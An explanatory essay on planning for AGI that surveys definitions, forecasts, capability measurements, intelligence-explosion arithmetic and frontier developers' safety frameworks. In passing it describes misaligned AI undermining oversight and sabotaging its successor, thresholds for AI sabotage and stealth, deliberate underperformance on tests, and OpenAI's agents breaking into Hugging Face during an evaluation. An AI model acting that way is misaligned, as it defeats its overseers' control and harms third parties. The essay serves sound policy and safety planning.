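# Preparing for the arrival of AGI: what safety plans by frontier developers and governments need to cover

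## What a plan for AGI is and why people ask for one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have said they intend to build it. They are among the few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In a plan for AGI, a developer or government decides in advance which abilities to look for in such systems and who will do what when one of those abilities appears.

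Developers plan for their own models, while governments divide the work among several bodies. AI security institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test advanced models. Security agencies deal with theft, foreign rivals and attacks, while economic ministries need to consider jobs and tax. Emergency services need to know how to keep hospitals and power running if an AI-assisted attack disabled infrastructure.

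### Definitions of AGI

There is no agreed definition of AGI. METR's *AGI*, an overview by a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, starts with a 1997 definition from international security, under which AGI could take the place of human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Its *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published five years later, refers instead to systems "generally smarter than humans". These definitions differ because software could outperform people at most paid work by being fast and tireless, without being smarter in general. Others have used economic thresholds, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output.

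How precise a definition of AGI needs to be depends on its use. David Frelinger and Karl Mueller, who study how the United States should handle its AI competition with China, use a loose one. On a podcast from their research institute, RAND (2026), Mueller described AGI as shorthand for AI that is considerably more advanced than today's, at least as good as people at a fairly wide range of functions, and able to improve itself with little human help. He said they were not committed to any one definition because most of their advice would apply to any AI of similar power.

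Forecasters need something tighter, because they have to be able to tell whether a date was right. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. It must also cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. A system that beat nearly every lawyer and programmer but only matched the average translator would not qualify. Nor would one that did $80 worth of human work for $450. (Even here the wording wobbles: a footnote to the same post has AI outperforming top human performance on "the vast majority" of such tasks.)

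The choice of definition can move the estimated date of AGI's arrival by decades. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few months earlier, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had given an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a date of 2050 if that happens. Some of that gap reflects real disagreement about what AI can do, but a good deal of it probably comes from different definitions of AGI. One expert told Information Age that she could not call Astra AGI because no definition was stable enough to judge it by, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI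 an "irrelevant marketing term".

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains that AGI was always a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas, which did no harm while AI was far from all of them. But AI's abilities grew unevenly, so today's systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. Toner would rather people name the milestone they have in mind and say what it would change. For example, fully automated AI R&D, in which AI systems do the research and engineering to build better AI systems, could set off an intelligence explosion, a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in capability. AI as adaptable as a person could put people out of work permanently. AI that no longer needed humans to supply its energy or chips could keep operating without any humans.

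OpenAI and Microsoft once signed a deal in which a lot of money depended on when AGI arrived, because Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology lasted until then. Under the terms that the programmer Simon Willison collected, OpenAI would declare that AGI had arrived and an independent panel of experts would check. The Decoder pointed out that the companies had published neither a definition of AGI nor the panel's criteria. The clause has since lapsed, but a safety plan could repeat the mistake with more at stake. If a company promises to slow down "when we reach AGI", the promise depends on who decides that AGI has arrived, and that may well be the company that would lose money by slowing down.

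A plan should therefore tie its steps to specific abilities, such as doing a week of AI research unaided, or finding and exploiting an unknown flaw in a hospital's software. Testers can at least try to find out whether a model has these abilities. But a list of abilities can leave out the one that turns out to matter, and somebody has to keep revising it. "AGI" still works as a name for the plan's general subject, which is roughly how RAND's researchers use it.

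### The four dangers

**Misuse** means that a person uses a capable model to do harm. The standard worries are biological weapons and cyberattacks. METR cites OpenAI's 2024 tests of its o1 model, in which the model's instructions for chemical and biological weapons were rated above experts' own 72% of the time. Building a working weapon also takes materials and laboratory skill, but METR notes that AI could help with those stages too.

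**Loss of control** is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intent and they cannot readily stop or correct it. METR's overview covers a range of cases, from people passively giving up oversight to a system actively undermining it. A company or ministry can lose control passively, even without a hostile system, by handing over more and more decisions until nobody there could take them back. The active case requires a system that is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers intended, and capable enough to pursue its own goals.

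**Concentration of power** would follow if AGI gave one group a lead that nobody else could check. In 2023, OpenAI gave the example of an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence (AI far smarter than people). The AI Futures blog, whose writers produced the scenario *AI 2027*, describes a US case in which a company's executives and a small group of officials decide how much existential risk is acceptable, with no time to ask Congress or the public.

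**Disruption too fast for institutions** covers harm from a technology that works as intended. Laws, schools, labour markets and armed forces take years to adapt. OpenAI said its main reason for releasing stronger models step by step was to let people and governments adjust while the stakes were still low. It is unclear whether AGI would cause mass unemployment; METR lists the speed of adoption and regulatory barriers among the deciding factors. Frelinger and Mueller are more worried about war. They argue that if two rival states each believe the first to build AGI wins everything, both become unpredictable and more likely to misread each other.

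A measure that reduces one danger can increase another. Tight security helps protect a model from theft, but it can also shut out independent experts who might have noticed that the model was misaligned. Putting all AGI work under one government project might end a reckless race between companies but leave very few people in charge of the result. So a plan that covers only one of the four dangers can look better than it is.

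### Why plan beforehand

The AI Futures writers make the fullest case for deciding early. They expect a leading company to face a choice, perhaps within weeks, about whether to give control of its computers to an AI system that does research and that the company does not understand. A misaligned system could sabotage the development of its successor. Holding back an aligned one would waste the company's lead and some useful safety research. They also think companies will choose more fairly now, while none of them knows which rules will favour it. Later, when the company's valuation is soaring, its chief executive and shareholders would have a strong financial reason not to pause.

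OpenAI, however, remarked in 2023 that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which makes "planning in a vacuum" very difficult. Frelinger compares the road to AGI to unmapped rapids, where the route that looked safe may end at a boulder. This is a fair objection to a plan built around one forecast, but it has much less force against if-then commitments. In these, a party promises in advance to take a given step if a model reaches a stated level of ability, so no date is needed. Such commitments also have some value for readers who think AGI is decades off because, as METR points out, weaker systems could bring the same risks to a lesser degree.

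### How the demand arose, 2023–2024

Altman published *Planning for AGI and beyond* on February 24, 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT. Besides gradual release, he wanted independent audits before new systems came out and public standards for when a developer should stop a training run or withdraw a model. He also wanted major governments to have insight into large training runs. He wrote that the balance between the benefits and harms of release could shift "at some point", and that OpenAI would then significantly change its plans. He did not say how anyone would know when that point had come.

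In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared OpenAI's post to a hypothetical ExxonMobil statement promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change starts to be a real threat. Daniel Bashir (2023), in *Don't "Plan for AGI" Yet*, thought that models like ChatGPT still had fundamental limitations. He also argued, in a point that has held up better, that people might do better to drop the term "AGI" and say what they mean.

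Other developers were making similar promises. Up to mid-2023, according to AI Futures, the companies said many of the right things "without much specificity". In September 2023 Anthropic published the first safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what it does if it finds them. Anthropic named the test results that would count as warnings and promised not to train or deploy a model past the next threshold if it could not meet the safety and security requirements for that level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted their own frameworks within about a year.

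Governments took up the idea at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, which followed a first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, they agreed to publish safety frameworks, to define thresholds for "intolerable" risk and not to develop or deploy models beyond them. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2024* (2024) quotes Rishi Sunak, then the UK's prime minister, as saying that the commitments would bring accountability for the companies' "plans to develop safe AI". The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks.

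All of this was voluntary. Four developers had earlier agreed at Bletchley to let the UK's institute test models before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had not yet given that access, according to a Politico report that Computer Weekly cited in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's executives and board on readiness for AGI, announced that he was leaving after more than six years. Fortune (2024) reported that he wanted to work with fewer constraints. In his post *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI, and that the world was not ready either.

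Brundage did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute his view that neither the company nor the world was ready for AGI. By readiness he meant the ability to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable systems safely, securely and beneficially. He disliked the word AGI, which suggests a single threshold. He treated whether the company and the world were *on track* to be ready in time as a separate question, which depended on safety culture, regulation and how hard safety turned out to be. Still, he thought the gaps were large enough to occupy the rest of his career, and he was well placed to judge. He later became founding executive director of an institute for verifying and evaluating AI, according to Lawfare's *Miles Brundage*.

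### A company's plan and a government's plan

Brundage distinguished OpenAI's readiness to look after powerful AI from the world's readiness to manage it, which includes regulating OpenAI. The plans likewise differ in whether they address a developer's own readiness or the world's.

A developer plans for its own models. It can retrain them, restrict who uses them, delay their release or switch them off, mostly without asking anyone, but it cannot impose rules on its rivals. The AI Futures writers urge companies to plan, but say bluntly that rules for all American developers, an agreement with China, and the pooling of scarce researchers and computing power all need a government.

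A government plans for every developer within its reach, and for the people and services that an AI system might harm. It can pass laws, spend money and negotiate with other states. But it knows little about what happens inside the companies unless they tell it, and it cannot repair a model. Mueller also doubts that governments can do much to influence how fast the technology develops.

Companies and governments also work at different speeds. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and the AI Futures Project gave August 2026 as the start of enforcement for the code of practice that guides developers of general-purpose models in following it. In *AI 2027*, a company might have only weeks to act. That scenario is towards the fast end of opinion, but even if it is wrong by a factor of ten, a government that starts drafting its powers when the crisis begins will finish too late. If it wants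 to be able to act within hours, it has to pass laws and hire staff years ahead.

### Five questions for any part of a plan

Readers can test both kinds of plan by asking, for each step, who acts, on what sign, with what power, by when, and what happens if that fails. This invented line passes: "If a model under test obtains a password that nobody gave it, the security lead on duty uses her authority to cut its network access within 15 minutes; if she cannot, the data centre's operator disconnects the machines." It may still be a bad rule (15 minutes could be far too long), but people can argue about it, rehearse it and notice when somebody breaks it.

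The two promises from 2023 do less well, though Anthropic's is clearly the better one.

| | OpenAI, February 2023: change its release plans if the balance shifts | Anthropic, September 2023: hold back a model if safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| On what sign? | Harms of release come to outweigh benefits; no measurement given | Stated results on tests for dangerous abilities |
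| With what power? | Control of its own releases | Control of its own training and releases |
| By when? | "At some point" | Before training or deploying a model past the next threshold |
| What if that fails? | No fallback for this step | No outside body can enforce the promise |

The 27 governments at Seoul did no better than OpenAI had. They gave themselves some months to develop proposals, but they had not yet written the thresholds, so none of them had a sign to act on.

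## Choosing the dates and scenarios to plan for

An if-then commitment can be made without a date, but the preparation for carrying it out has to be scheduled. A government that promises to inspect every model past some threshold must first hire inspectors, and someone has to decide whether to start hiring this year or in 2035. Experts' forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades. They are unlikely to resolve this disagreement in time, but planners can make considerable progress without a resolution.

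### How far apart the forecasts are

The AI Futures Project forecasts some of the earliest dates for AGI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

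The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is at the late end of the forecasts. Its median date for AGI is 2050, assuming most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert put the chance of that agreement at 80%, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%, though medians don't combine exactly.

Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, sits in between. In early 2026 its users gave a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). TechBullion is a shaky source, though. It gives 2040 as the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, where Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, give 2047. (Theirs is a RAND review that language models mostly drafted and people directed and checked.)

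| Forecaster | Made in | What arrives | When | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary | Probably 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus users | Early 2026 | AGI, by the platform's criteria | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | None reported |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | AI that beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work | Median 2050 | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 |

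Forecasts also depend on wording. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but expected full automation of labour only by 2116. Some forecasters don't define AGI at all. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, complains that the investor Nathan Benaich's annual State of AI Report predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it, so nobody can score the prediction a year later.

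Planners would benefit from knowing who has forecast well so far. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. For example, they expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had $100 billion by July. AI experts also underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

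This is a reason to lean towards earlier dates, but perhaps only slightly. Sarma and colleagues warn that skill at short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to forecasting AGI, where no forecast has yet come due. Most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

### What the measurements show

METR's task horizon has the longest record. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks, ranging from a second's work to problems that can take experts eight hours, and rated each by how long it takes a person. A model's horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, and it depends heavily on the rate chosen. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model in late 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only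 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Most forecasters expected the 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that it did so in April.

The horizon doubled about every seven months at first, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Suppose it stood at three hours in April 2026. Two years of three-month doublings would raise it to 768 hours, almost five months of full-time work. Seven-month doublings would raise it to 32 hours, less than a week's work. A planner who uses the trend therefore has to judge from other evidence whether the recent pace will last. The tasks used to measure the horizon also have clear answers, unlike much of what people do at work, so even a horizon of months wouldn't amount to AGI.

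The companies' figures on automated AI R&D are more directly relevant to an intelligence explosion. Anthropic says the share of its approved code that AI wrote rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It also says that AI was doing 26% of its R&D work largely on its own by August 2026, up from 1% in March, with people supervising only at a high level. But Anthropic has an interest in looking advanced, and AI could write most of the code while contributing much less of the progress.

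The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR studied internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's benchmark estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

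There are good reasons to doubt that number. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR also conceded that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). And outsiders can't check the result, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that the details could give other developers a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026), and he may well be right.

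Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. A company doesn't speed up by the same factor as its staff, partly because experiments still need computing time. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* contains a guess that researchers would have to work about five times faster to double the pace of progress.

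METR's estimate was nevertheless the biggest reason for the AI Futures Project's move to 2027. Lifland and colleagues read it as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied a less than 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. The forecast doesn't rest on METR alone, since the group's simple extrapolations from other data also point to between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But it still relies a lot on one heavily redacted study of one company.

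### The argument for an intelligence explosion

In September 2026, 22 researchers, including senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, described how such an acceleration could reinforce itself. Their paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026), focuses on software because a company can use a better model for research almost at once, whereas new chips take years.

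They describe a loop in which AI systems that can do research enlarge the research workforce, and that workforce builds better systems, which enlarge it again. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and that a researcher's working day corresponds to about 500,000 tokens. If expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's, that output would match the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

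Whether progress then speeds up depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Let A be the quality of the software and E the amount of research labour. Chan and colleagues use a standard growth equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, so A's growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress therefore accelerates if r = λ/β is greater than 1, and slows if r is less than 1.

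Averaging estimates from three subfields of AI gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of A takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. A year's worth of today's progress would then take about five weeks. The 17 months start when AI R&D is fully automated, which has not happened.

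A modest change in λ undoes this result. If λ were 0.81, r would be 0.8, each doubling would take 15% longer than the last, and the same nine doublings would take more than six years. The data don't rule that out, because the 90% interval for r includes values well below 1 in two of the three subfields. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the apparent software progress may have come from more hardware. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make r too low.

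If the experiments needed to improve software must grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. Tasks that resist automation, shortages of training data and training runs of three months or more could each slow the loop. They conclude that an explosion is possible and deserves urgent preparation, but they don't put a probability on it. For planners, the main effect of an explosion would be less time between a clear warning and the moment when a safeguard has to work.

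### From forecasts to start dates

Sarma and colleagues advise planners to build scenarios from forecasts instead of planning around one date. Defence planners similarly prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely. A small set of AGI scenarios might include automated AI R&D in 2027 followed by an intelligence explosion, steady progress to human-level systems in the early 2030s, and a world where AGI arrives after 2050 or never but cheap, powerful, narrower systems are everywhere. The scenarios should differ enough that planners would act differently in each.

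The planner next lists every preparation with its lead time, which runs from the decision to make the preparation until the preparation works. For a law, that includes drafting, passage, hiring and at least one rehearsal. The planner then counts back from the date each preparation is needed to find the latest date for the decision. The lead times below are invented, and the dates assume that the plan is being written in November 2026.

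| Preparation | Lead time | Latest start for a need at the end of 2027 | Latest start for a need at the end of 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency contact list and one rehearsal | 3 months | October 2027 | October 2032 |
| Team of government testers with security clearance | 18 months | July 2026 (missed) | July 2031 |
| Law giving a minister emergency powers | 2 years | January 2026 (missed) | January 2031 |
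| Retraining scheme for a million people | 4 years | January 2024 (missed) | January 2029 |

A preparation that misses the date for the fast scenario can still be ready in time for the slower ones. Meanwhile, a government can arrange something cruder for the fast scenario, such as borrowing ten testers from a defence laboratory, but the plan needs to list this cruder version separately. Sarma and colleagues admit that on the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they discuss would not be ready in time.

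The right date to plan for varies by subject. Security measures should probably assume the shorter plausible timelines, since a dangerous ability matters as soon as a model has it. Help for displaced workers can start once there are signs of displacement, provided the offices and budgets to deliver it already exist.

### When a preparation is worth its cost

Counting back shows when to start a preparation, but not whether it is worth making. Under the cost-loss rule, which meteorologists use for acting on uncertain forecasts, a preparation is worth making if the probability that it will be needed is greater than its cost divided by the loss it would avoid.

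Suppose a preparation costs 1 and would avoid a loss of 100. It is worth buying if the chance of needing it is above a threshold of 1%. At a 10% chance, doing nothing has an expected loss of 10, so spending 1 is better. At 0.5%, the expected loss is 0.5, so it is better to keep the money. The rule counts only the loss that the preparation would avoid. If it would work one time in five, the avoidable loss averages 20 and the threshold rises to 5%.

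This makes disagreement about dates much less of an obstacle to planning. A sceptic might give a 3% chance that a government will face a dangerous AGI-level system by 2030, while a colleague gives 60%. If the contact list costs 1 and avoids a loss of 100, both should support it, because its threshold is 1%. They will disagree about a year-long halt to frontier training that costs 30 to avoid the same loss, because its threshold is 30%. They could approve the contact list this month and keep debating the halt.

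Lead times complicate the rule, because a measure helps only if it is ready before it is needed. Someone who is nearly certain that AGI will arrive in 2027 therefore has less reason to start a four-year retraining scheme than someone who expects it in 2033, and more reason to spend the money on rehearsals.

### Can the rule justify anything?

Sarma and colleagues object that arguments from lopsided losses can justify almost any amount of precaution. If the avoidable loss rises from 100 to a million, the probability needed to justify precaution drops to one in a million, and nobody can show that the chance of an AI catastrophe is lower than that. The harms of precaution are also easy to underestimate. Badly designed rules can favour large companies, hold back open-source work and discourage research whose absence nobody will notice.

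One answer to uncertainty about when and how AGI will arrive is to favour measures that are useful in many futures. A government that employs people who understand AI will benefit from them whether AGI comes in 2030, in 2050 or by a quite different route. If a testing team costs 5 units and does work worth 4 even without AGI, planners need the AGI scenario to justify only the remaining 1. This approach works well for expertise and measurement, but it doesn't help with strict safety rules that make sense only if AGI is close. Officials can also describe almost any pet project as useful in many futures, so they should have to say what the use is.

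The rule also provides a partial answer, because each new safeguard can only avoid the loss that earlier ones leave. Suppose the loss starts at 100, and each safeguard costs 1 and stops 80% of what remains. The first avoids 80, so its threshold is about 1%. The second avoids 16, with a threshold of about 6%, and the third avoids 3.2, with a threshold of 31%. More spending stops being justified fairly soon, but only if people accept a finite figure for the loss, and those who worry about human extinction often won't.

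Another response is to release the money in stages as signposts appear. A ministry might spend 5% of a project's cost now on designs and contracts, and the other 95% only if a specified signpost appears. If the chance of that is 10%, the expected spending is 14.5% of the full cost. This is a good deal when the remaining work can be finished between the signpost's appearance and the time the project is needed.

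That gap may be short. Sarma and colleagues give AI substantially automating more than half of AI research as one reason to reconsider longer timelines. Anthropic's share of mostly autonomous R&D work, a similar measure, rose by about five percentage points a month between March and August 2026. At that rate, it would pass half around January 2027. A ministry that then needed two more years to finish its project would be far too late for the AI Futures Project's scenario.

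Signs can also reach the public late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That is a delay of almost four months, even though the reviewers had unusual access. Anyone who looked only at released models could have argued that the pace had barely changed, as the blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. So staged spending suits projects that take months to finish, but the slow parts of longer projects have to come before the sign.

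Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic triggers. AI has passed professional exams and beaten tests that their designers expected to last for years, yet policy has hardly changed. One compromise is to release a modest sum automatically when a trigger is met and require a named official to decide on the rest within 30 days.

### How the method goes wrong

The most common mistake is probably to plan for only one scenario. The AI Futures Project's changing forecasts show why this is risky. The project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In February 2026, its researchers judged that progress was running at about two-thirds of the pace they had expected and moved their AGI forecast to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). By November, they again expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They were right to revise their forecasts as evidence came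 in, but a ministry that had followed them would have rushed its preparations, relaxed for nine months and then found that it had missed the dates for starting most of them.

Planners can fail just as badly with a comfortable scenario. By the panel's own estimate, if they aim to be ready in 2050, they have an even chance of being late if AGI comes this century. Choosing a date between the two, such as 2038, doesn't help either, because the plan would be too late if AGI arrived in 2027 and might be out of date if it arrived in 2050.

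The forecast of 2027 assumes no substantial slowdown. If a government's plan includes ordering one, the government can't use that date for what happens afterwards and needs a separate estimate of how much time the slowdown would add.

These mistakes are usually visible in the planning documents before they do harm. For example, every exercise may end with the same crisis, every project may finish in the same year, or the start dates may all be unchanged after three revisions to the forecast. A reviewer can catch most of these mistakes by asking, for each budget line, which scenario it is meant for and what the ministry would do with it if AGI came ten years earlier or later.

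## Setting capability thresholds and stating what follows

A start date tells planners when to begin preparing, but they also need to know when the preparations must be in use. Frontier developers rely on capability thresholds for this, which are specified levels of dangerous ability that call for specified safeguards. They publish these thresholds in their safety frameworks. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve described safeguards for released models, but only nine set capability thresholds and eight gave conditions for halting development.

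### How a safety framework works

A company first has to decide which dangers its thresholds will cover. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers a danger only if AI could plausibly lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Testers must be able to measure the ability involved. The harm must also be one that the tools available in 2021 could not have brought about, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological weapons meet all these criteria. Mass unemployment, however large, probably doesn't, because governments would have some time to respond.

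One awkward result of requiring abilities to be measurable is that OpenAI keeps some of those most relevant to loss of control, such as deliberately underperforming on tests and sabotaging safeguards, on a separate list for research. It puts an ability there if nobody can measure it rigorously yet, or if it does harm only by weakening other protections.

The company then writes a threat model, which describes how the ability could lead to harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) identifies the main barrier to a new kind of biological or chemical weapon as expertise that perhaps a few hundred people have. A model therefore reaches the threshold if a well-funded team could use it instead of recruiting one of those people. If the main barrier is actually laboratory skill or materials, the threshold is in the wrong place, even if the company tests for it well.

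Next, the company chooses a test and the score at which it will act. That score has to be below the threshold because models improve between tests. Suppose the threshold is the ability to complete research tasks that take a person 160 hours, and the company tests every six months (both numbers are invented). If the length of task that models can complete doubles every three months, it can quadruple between tests, so the company should act at 40 hours. If it doubles every seven months, 88 hours is low enough. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes "alert thresholds" for this purpose. Anthropic once required a sixfold buffer, but dropped the figure in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine the right size.

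The company also sets out the safeguards in advance. OpenAI has two capability levels. A model at the High level needs protections against misuse before release, since the main worry is what users might do with it. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, because it could be dangerous before anyone outside the company has used it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to RAND's security levels for protection against theft, where a higher number means a company could keep out a more capable attacker.

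Finally, somebody has to decide whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. They need both bodies' approval only if their case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to an unnamed "appropriate governance function".

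Procedures like these also need people to run them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### The three frameworks compared

OpenAI's framework is the oldest of the three now in force. In July 2026, during an evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A month later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the framework, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) treated as a rewrite. By November 18, when OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) came out, the company had introduced safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use)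 and a safety review before a model moves to each new stage. But OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework, so the thresholds still date from April 2025.

| Danger | Company | Threshold | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training | Filters dangerous requests, controls exemptions, guards the model against theft |
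| | OpenAI (High) | Meaningful help for novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | Adds safeguards against misuse before release; High-standard security |
| | Google DeepMind | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Writes a safety case before release; recommends security level 2+ |
| New biological or chemical weapons | Anthropic | Can replace a scarce specialist on a well-funded team | Extends the protections above to more uses; advises policymakers |
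| | OpenAI (Critical) | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological one without human help | Halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Cyberattacks | OpenAI (High) | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of security flaws | Adds safeguards against misuse before release, and against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
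| | OpenAI (Critical) | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack, without human help | Halts development, as above |
| | Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Writes a safety case before release; recommends security level 2+ |
| Automated AI R&D | Anthropic | Can replace all its researchers at up to five times the cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Logs and analyses critical AI development, tests alignment, researches much stronger security |
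| | OpenAI (High) | As useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer | High-standard security |
| | OpenAI (Critical) | A superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for months | Halts development, as above |
| | Google DeepMind | AI substantially accelerates progress, or can replace any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Writes a safety case before release or risky internal use; recommends security level 3 for acceleration and 4 for full automation |
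| AI acting against its operators | Anthropic | Enough trust, access and skill to make catastrophic sabotage plausible | Reports on the AI's abilities and tendencies, and on its own monitoring |
| | Google DeepMind | Enough stealth and awareness of its situation that the company can't rule out serious harm to human control | Reassesses the risk periodically and adds monitoring if needed |

The three frameworks do not all cover the same dangers. Anthropic sets no threshold for cyberattacks, the only danger on which OpenAI has declared its highest level. OpenAI sets none for a model that acts against its operators. Only Google DeepMind sets a threshold for large-scale manipulation, and it calls that threshold exploratory. None of the three sets a threshold for concentration of power. Anthropic comes closest by recommending that, once AI can automate R&D, developers restrict what even their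 own chief executives can do with internal models.

The entries for Anthropic are also weaker than they seem. In February 2026 it separated its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the table lists only its own plans. Its recommendations for the industry are much stricter. For automated R&D, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that not even a powerful state could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic won't promise to meet these standards alone, because if careful companies stopped, the least careful would set the pace. The change weakened its 2023 promise to pause.

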